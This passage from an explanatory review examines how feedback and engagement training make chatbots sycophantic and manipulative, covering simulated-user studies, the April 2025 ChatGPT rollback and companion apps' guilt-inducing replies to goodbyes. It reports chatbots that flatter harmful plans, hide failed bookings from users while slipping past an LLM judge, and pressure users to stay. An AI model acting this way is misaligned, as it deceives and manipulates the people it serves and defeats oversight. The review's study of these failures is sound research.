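Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic chatbots released by other teams. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable chatbots sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. In one case, the rate rose from 30% in the original model to 64% in the chatbot. The teams had changed several things at once, so the mixture of users may not be the cause of the increase.

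### Safety data, filters and tests

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. In therapy conversations, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

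The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. Users might eventually discover a false confirmation at the airport, but would have much more trouble recognising that a remark about the weather in New York was meant to hide a failed booking.

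Standard sycophancy tests often missed the problem as well. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model changes its quiz answers to match a user's suggestion, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. Scores often hardly changed after training, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable. Neither test includes anyone who resembles an exploitable therapy user, so neither prompts the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that scores on standard sycophancy questions moved by no more than about four points in models that had become 6 to 25 points more likely to side with at-fault posters.

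An auditor therefore needs test conversations that resemble the ones in which the model received its rewards. The developer has those conversations, but outsiders usually don't.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

These experiments are open to criticism because no real person rated anything. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their setup are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that always turn out well, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is. The 2% result also means that the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority of users. An experiment with real people would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, probably unethical. Williams and colleagues also cite research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to mislead the evaluators.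 They consider this harder for a model to learn, since it usually has no information about the evaluator it is trained to please.

The experiment shows that targeting is possible, and it is a good reply to anyone who doubts that exploitable users exist. It is less convincing about whether a company's real feedback would be enough to find them, and it leaves open how much would be needed. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas only about one in a thousand replies from Meta's assistant gets a heart. If 2% of users were exploitable and gave hearts at the average rate, a million replies would get only about 20 hearts from them, probably mostly for harmless replies. A company with billions of messages might still collect enough examples, but it would also combine hearts with other rewards that discourage harmful advice.

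Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because companion apps differ from other chatbots in many ways, including who uses them.

### Evidence from real preference data

Research on human preferences supports this mechanism but suggests that it explains only part of the sycophancy in finished models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how agreeable the replies were in three large sets of human comparisons. Ties were the most common result. Across all comparisons, including ties, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference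 was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Chatbot Arena, the set with the 8.6-point gap, comes from a public site where people vote on replies to their own messages, so its votes are the closest of the three to thumbs-up feedback. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, its voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points among crowdworkers in another set and slightly negative in the third, which sampled annotators from five countries. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, although the three sets differ in other ways.

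Reward models learn some of this preference. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, as Chai did, made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

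It is less clear how much this contributes to the sycophancy of a finished chatbot. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, as they were on release. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models may have inherited their sycophancy indirectly from human ratings.

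When sycophancy appears in training also depends on what counts as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models. Even models with no post-training shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. After post-training, models gave in to such objections much more often, and this increase had already appeared at the supervised stage. Preference training then made models in one family more likely to give in and models in another less likely.

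Some sycophancy may have little to do with approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions, each paired with a false claim. The models followed claims from apparently credible sources more often than claims from the user. Telling them that only an independent grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed the user's claim. This suggests that models give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt, at least on factual questions, but that doesn't explain why a chatbot would praise a plan to steal medicine. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a company might end up with a sycophantic model even if it never rewards agreement. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, a company that wants its model to look reliable benefits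 from answers close to what users already believe.

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, small models graded on these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models graded on their opposites. The team had chosen values likely to increase sycophancy. When they tested 20 values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

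## The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This is probably the best-documented case of user feedback making a widely used general assistant sycophantic. OpenAI published two explanations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

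### From candidate to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. User feedback had already strongly shaped the model, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that had a lot of this training hardly improved on science or reasoning tests, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

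For the April update, engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They then A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

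OpenAI also had its Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, try the candidate, HH, in what the company calls a "vibe check". According to one member, the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's good metrics than to the team's concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

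OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every chat, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

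That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If they are right, hundreds of millions of people were still using an overly sycophantic model after the rollback, though it was less sycophantic than the one withdrawn.

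### Two accounts of the cause

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer post-mortem of 2 May, the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

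To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid reply 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead, so training favours flattery. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve all three. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no actual weights, so outsiders can't check whether this is what happened.

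The two accounts mostly agree. Users in the A/B test liked the update, some internal testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched it anyway without a release test for sycophancy. Both accounts also attribute the sycophancy to user approval. The teams that examined HH told the Times that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

Only OpenAI mentions that the primary reward was weakened and that the other changes may have contributed. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Only the Times reports that HH did better on daily return visits. OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests examine, but doesn't mention return visits in explaining this launch. Neither account gives the size of the difference in return visits. Since users also preferred HH's responses, nobody outside the company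 can tell whether OpenAI would have launched HH without the better return rate.

Accounts of the testing differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the Times version makes the launch look much worse, because it means the specialists had identified the problem beforehand.

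### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, tested maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some checks on topics such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on their business plan isn't malicious, so flattering them didn't count as a failure. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but hadn't yet added that work to its release process.

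OpenAI had little excuse for the gap. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already stated that sycophancy "erodes trust", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the responses and how they used the product. Someone who asks whether to open the cereal café may prefer an enthusiastic answer to a cautious one and come back the next day to plan the menu. Every measure in the test then goes up, even if the advice was unsound or the user later regrets taking it. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI behaviour, warned in Fortune (2025) that people might make major decisions using advice designed to make them feel good.

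Averages also hide harm to small groups. If 10,000 people test each version and half of them return the next day, the margin of error on the comparison is about 1.4 percentage points. A new version that drives away ten people who would otherwise have returned lowers the return rate by only 0.1 points, which is too small a change to detect reliably. Some of the people harmed may even raise the average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe some users who came back daily for many hours. Each of those days counts as a success in a measure of daily return. How far the chatbot caused these crises is disputed, and OpenAI, among others, considers the question open.

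The public complained about a version that test users had liked, which is odd. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most people were still quite happy with it. Alternatively, people may enjoy flattery at first but find it grating after many replies. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which favours the second explanation. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes user ratings from the days after the launch, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

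### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI says that its aim is "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong repeated to the Times the company's view that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI has also argued that its goals match its users' goals, because people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. Tracking use was once controversial inside the company. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that when he introduced measures of use in early 2023, colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product.

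The defence has some merit. A person can give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer within seconds, but someone who keeps getting broken code will probably go elsewhere, so return visits should catch some failures that ratings miss. HH counts against this argument, however, because people returned to it more often, according to the Times, and OpenAI itself soon judged it unacceptable.

HH was also supposed to be better at science and coding, so some of the extra visits may have reflected real usefulness. The A/B test compared whole versions, so it couldn't separate the effect of usefulness from that of flattery. OpenAI would have needed to test a version with the same abilities and less flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but this would help only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than whether people keep coming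 back.

### GPT-5 and the complaints of coldness

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. OpenAI safety researchers who had studied heavy users with MIT suggested prompting people to take breaks, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August, months after the study appeared.

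GPT-5 followed the same month. This time OpenAI trained directly against sycophancy, scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real responses, a measurement missing from the April test, and found 69% less of it among free users and 75% less among paying users. However, if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, some of the improvement could come from the model learning the grader's criteria.

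When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT with no transition period, and many users complained that the new one was colder. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the launch a "product and trust crisis". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users (Willison, 2025), and it was soon adjusting GPT-5's tone as well.

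Besides finding GPT-5 cold, users objected to losing their choice of model and to limits on how much they could use the reasoning version. Still, the episode shows how far users' feeling of trust can differ from a model's reliability. By OpenAI's measurements, the main GPT-5 model gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o did, and it flattered people less, so trust that matched reliability would have risen. The complaints show only that some users' trust fell, because nobody surveyed users' trust before and after the switch, and satisfied users had less reason to post about it.

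### Growth targets and the return of user signals

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. According to four employees, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal shows that OpenAI still treated daily use as a measure of success after HH. It doesn't alone show that anyone made the model more flattering, since the company could also pursue it through faster responses or better advertising.

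Altman's "code red" memo that December was more closely connected to training. In it, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of LM Arena. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o remembered the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. A spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

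That claim is at least plausible, because OpenAI now had tests that it had lacked in April. In October it had also created a test set for emotional reliance, which the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes. But HH had passed all the formal tests used in April, and a company that trains harder on user preferences depends more on its tests covering the right things.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from users who preferred the old model's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. This figure probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it deliberately.

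### The 2026 Model Spec

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. It keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask the model to argue for a side, but it shouldn't take that side merely because it thinks they want to hear it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

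The Spec also addresses the kind of regret that the April test couldn't measure. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval" and asks its own models to consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking longer. For example, the model might point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style.

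The old Model Spec already forbade flattery when OpenAI launched HH, so better wording in the new version offers little protection unless training and release tests enforce it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several models against an earlier version and found that GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Their 596 prompts cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three prompts for each. The prompts are short, everyday conversations, so a model that becomes more flattering over weeks of chat with the same person could still score well.

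## Conversation tactics that keep users from leaving

Meta's heart reward made its assistant say goodbye when nobody was leaving. Users of companion apps, by contrast, often find that when they say goodbye, the chatbot gives them a reason to stay. Whatever causes these replies, researchers can measure how common they are, how well they keep users from leaving and how much they reduce users' goodwill.

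### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg". About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, contained one, compared with about 12% in the other two collections. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest conversations, partly because a longer conversation has more places for a farewell to appear. An app can use a goodbye to detect when a user is about to leave.

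The team then tested six companion apps, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the answer. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so that earlier chats couldn't affect the reply. Two of the authors judged whether each reply was manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories:

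- Premature exit (34% of the manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?"
- Emotional pressure to respond (20%) presses the user with questions.
- Fear of missing out (16%) hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie or "one more thing" the chatbot wants to say.
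- Physical or coercive restraint (13%) implies that the user can't go without permission. In one reply the character grabs the user by the arm.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) means carrying on as if the user hadn't sent it.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fit more than one category.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.ai at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the number was far larger than the team had expected.

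The two judges almost always agreed, so they applied their categories consistently, but other people might disagree about which replies are manipulative. A friend can say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone, and such "premature exit" replies were the most common kind. Even without that category, at least a quarter of the replies from the five apps would count as manipulative.

### Why people stayed

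De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, one for each category except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

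All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. After the kind farewell used as the control, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages, so at least three-quarters sent none. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the average was 3.60. The increase is more than 14 times the control average, which is the source of the paper's much-quoted "14×". Participants sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer.

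The kind farewell was a fairly weak comparison because it gave users nothing to answer. A chatbot that asked "Shall I save that recipe first?" would probably also get a reply, and few people would call the question manipulative. The experiment didn't test such a question, so its results can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of inviting an answer.

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the replies' effect came through these feelings. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for the "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick protest. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the increases. Because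 participants rated their feelings from memory, the ratings are better evidence of which feelings accompanied staying than of what caused it.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had carried on. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of people replied politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough", and 15% objected. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A company that counts messages would record all these replies as engagement. Chai's training rule would also count them, since it gives a protest the same weight as a question.

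Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral farewell after chats of five and fifteen minutes. The reply worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on attachment, at least over such short periods.

### More use now, less goodwill later

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app. The user said they were leaving, and the chatbot gave either one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral one. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table shows these ratings alongside the results of the experiment with Jessie.

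| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (out of 100) | Negative word of mouth (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

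Coercive restraint can increase use immediately but damage goodwill later. It multiplied messages by about seven, so it would win an A/B test on conversation length, but it also raised the intention to quit by 28 points. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure trust directly, but people who call a reply manipulative presumably no longer believe the app is acting in their interest. Participants' sense of being manipulated was the most consistent predictor of the negative effects.

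The abstract's claim that the tactics that extend use also drive people away is too strong. Neither fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, nor premature exit had a detectable adverse effect on either measure. Participants rated both as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but the difference was evidently too small to drive them away.

The lack of a measured downside may partly reflect the study's design. The neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may also have put some people off and made the other replies look better by comparison. Readers never learned whether the "one more thing" was worth hearing, and someone who falls for it every night for a month may come to resent it. A later summary by De Freitas (2026), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to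 manipulate. All the downsides were also measured as stated intentions, and nobody checked whether real users left.

### Rewards, levels and notifications

Apps also retain users through features outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps as they stood in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on each app, first signing up, then exploring the free features, and finally paying for a subscription and cancelling it. The script included returning after 4 and 25 hours to see what the app had sent. Two people independently annotated each app's recordings from the second and third stages.

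Annotators counted 87 cases in which an app obscured, delayed or misrepresented information, 100 in which it skewed or restricted the user's choices, and 89 other dark patterns. Many involved money, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X". These totals are a poor way to rank the apps, because an app with more screens has more to annotate. Annotators disagreed on 12% of the "other" cases, twice the average rate, often over whether an ordinary marketing device had become manipulative.

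Replika, Linky and Paradot rewarded users with in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also rewarded them for switching on notifications. All three apps had levels that tracked the user's "relationship" with a character and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

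Rauh and colleagues also told each companion they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked why they would do that, and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's made a slightly guilt-inducing remark but then walked away, while Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank face. The researchers sent only one such message per app, so these replies don't show how often each app responds this way.

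### Tactics that people don't notice

If users leave an app when they feel manipulated, companies have a reason to avoid manipulation, but only the kind users notice. Benchmarks such as DarkBench use scripted prompts to test models for manipulative behaviour, but don't show whether people would notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 34 regular chatbot users aged 19 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same request. The researchers asked whether anything felt manipulative, without revealing that one reply in each pair was meant to be.

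Of 34 participants, 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations, and just as many noticed a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old. Only 19 noticed padding (needless length or extra questions that prolong a conversation), and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Padding and flattery are probably the tactics most relevant to a general assistant. Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about AI weren't clearly better at spotting manipulation.

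Some participants saw nothing wrong because the behaviour seemed normal for a chatbot. They took flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. Others cared only about getting an answer, or trusted the chatbot more than themselves. After reading a reply that placed the user's intelligence in the top 1–2%, one participant said she would immediately assume it was right. Another found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, until she read the neutral reply and wondered whether the praise could be dangerous.

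The paper reports that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, or 68%, but it also gives a conflicting total of 82.9%. The higher figure may include people who recognised a tactic only after the interviewer explained it. That would fit the results for flattery, where 17 people noticed the tactic but the later analysis counts 25 as having recognised it. Even the lower figure probably overstates how often people recognise these tactics in everyday use, when they have no neutral reply to compare against and nobody asks them about manipulation.

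Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 18.4% of the cases where they recognised manipulation, and in 32% of such cases when the tactic was flattery. One participant described it as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". People like this would rate the flattery favourably, and retention might not fall. A company that relies on complaints and cancellations to find manipulative behaviour will therefore mostly find crude tactics.

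### Does a clingy reply mean the company wanted it?

Developers build daily rewards deliberately, so their purpose is fairly clear, but a clingy reply could come about in several ways. Language models learn from human writing, in which lovers and friends often protest when someone leaves. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some may have been playing possessive partners. A developer may have told the model to be affectionate without thinking about goodbyes, or may have trained it to lengthen conversations. An audit that records only the reply can't distinguish between these explanations. De Freitas and colleagues leave to future research where the replies come from and whether designers know about them.

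They do suggest that design intent matters, pointing to the absence of manipulative replies from Flourish. But Flourish differs from PolyBuzz in much more than its business model. For example, it has a single companion focused on wellness. The other apps show no clear pattern. Chai has published the most detailed account of how it rewards replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps other than Flourish. Talkie had one of the highest rates, and its maker, MiniMax, has since described training on how long users stay engaged.

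The mix of tactics also looks odd for a system optimised for engagement. Fear of missing out gained by far the most messages with no measurable drawbacks, but it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. Emotional neglect was more common, even though it gained the fewest messages and had some of the largest drawbacks. This is only weak evidence against optimisation, because lonely users who are attached to a character might respond to neglect very differently from paid participants who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier. A better test would compare the same model before and after engagement training, as Meta did with hearts, and count the manipulative replies to goodbyes.

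Where a tactic comes from may not matter much to users. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of dark patterns that covers designs that benefit the provider at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. The origin matters more when accusing a company of manipulation. It also matters more for fixing the problem, since rewriting a character's instructions is much easier than retraining a model.

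### What the law covers

US states have moved quickly to regulate chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts around 100 bills in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) also counts nearly 100 and describes the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts only laws on companion chatbots, including those from 2025, and found that 12 states had them by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

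Most of these laws require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human and to respond properly to talk of suicide, and they forbid it to pose as a licensed professional. These provisions have little to do with engagement, and the ones that address it mainly protect minors. JCOTS lists limits on unpredictable rewards and on manipulative design. California's SB 243, which several states have copied, requires a break reminder every three hours for minors. That may help with very long sessions, but it wouldn't affect a reply like Jessie's, which came after 15 minutes. The focus on minors is partly a response to a White House executive order that discourages states from passing onerous AI laws but exempts child safety laws.

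New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when its governor signed S9051B (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law restricts twelve categories of companion features for under-18s, including simulated emotions and flattery. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness and instil guilt to keep young people talking, which is almost exactly what De Freitas and colleagues found. Brinsa adds that the law can apply to general assistants, and that providers must treat every user as a child until they establish otherwise.

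Adults have much less protection from these tactics. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require a "friction-free exit" for all users, which would ban designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying. It also wants the rules to cover every kind of chatbot, citing a British finding that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support use a product marketed for companionship. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. Many of SB 243's early supporters had already abandoned it after industry-requested changes, such as exemptions for video games and smart speakers.

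Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved the KIDS Act, which includes break reminders for minors after three hours. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from legislating on the matters it covers. Authorities can also use existing consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it hooks minors with deceptive and addictive design. Companies could also go to court, since it is unsettled whether the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

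The European Union's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" for users of any age, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An extra 80 seconds of chat probably wouldn't meet that threshold, though months of dependence might. Rauh and colleagues ask whether the ban covers the dark patterns they found, and note that regulators had not yet enforced the Act as of spring 2026. The Act also requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which Rauh and colleagues consider inadequate for apps built around long, intimate conversations. They want the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law, to cover companion apps explicitly. Italy has already fined Replika's maker €5 million, but for breaches of data protection.

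## Novelty signals and the quality of what is generated

In the goodbye experiments, the reply that kept users chatting longest promised "one more thing", so it relied on curiosity about something they hadn't heard yet. Companies can also build novelty into the system through the training reward, the choice of which model answers, a regenerate button or the ranking of a feed.

In training, a developer can add a diversity term to the reward:

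total reward = r(x, y) + λ · d(y)

Here r is the usual reward model's score for reply y in conversation x. The term d measures how much the reply differs from earlier ones, for example by the share of its words that didn't appear in the last ten replies, and λ sets how much that difference counts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a familiar, correct answer has r = 1.0 and d = 0.2, while an answer built around an invented anecdote has r = 0.8 and d = 0.9. The correct answer scores higher when λ is 0.2 (1.04 to 0.98), but the invented one scores higher when λ is 0.5 (1.25 to 1.10). Because a factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, a strong diversity term favours errors. MiniMax's approach of stopping training when output becomes less varied is gentler, because it never rewards a reply for being different.

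A regenerate button gives the user a new reply on request. Chai's reward model counted each press as a failure, but someone who enjoys a role-play may press the button just to see what else the character might say. The record of a press doesn't show whether the user disliked the reply or was curious about another.

A feed can favour items that the user hasn't seen. On an ordinary video site, somebody has to film each new item, but a video generator can supply new items almost without limit, and many may be slight variations on something the user watched yesterday. A ranking rule that checks only whether the user has seen that exact video therefore rewards generating more videos.

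### Chai's blended chatbot

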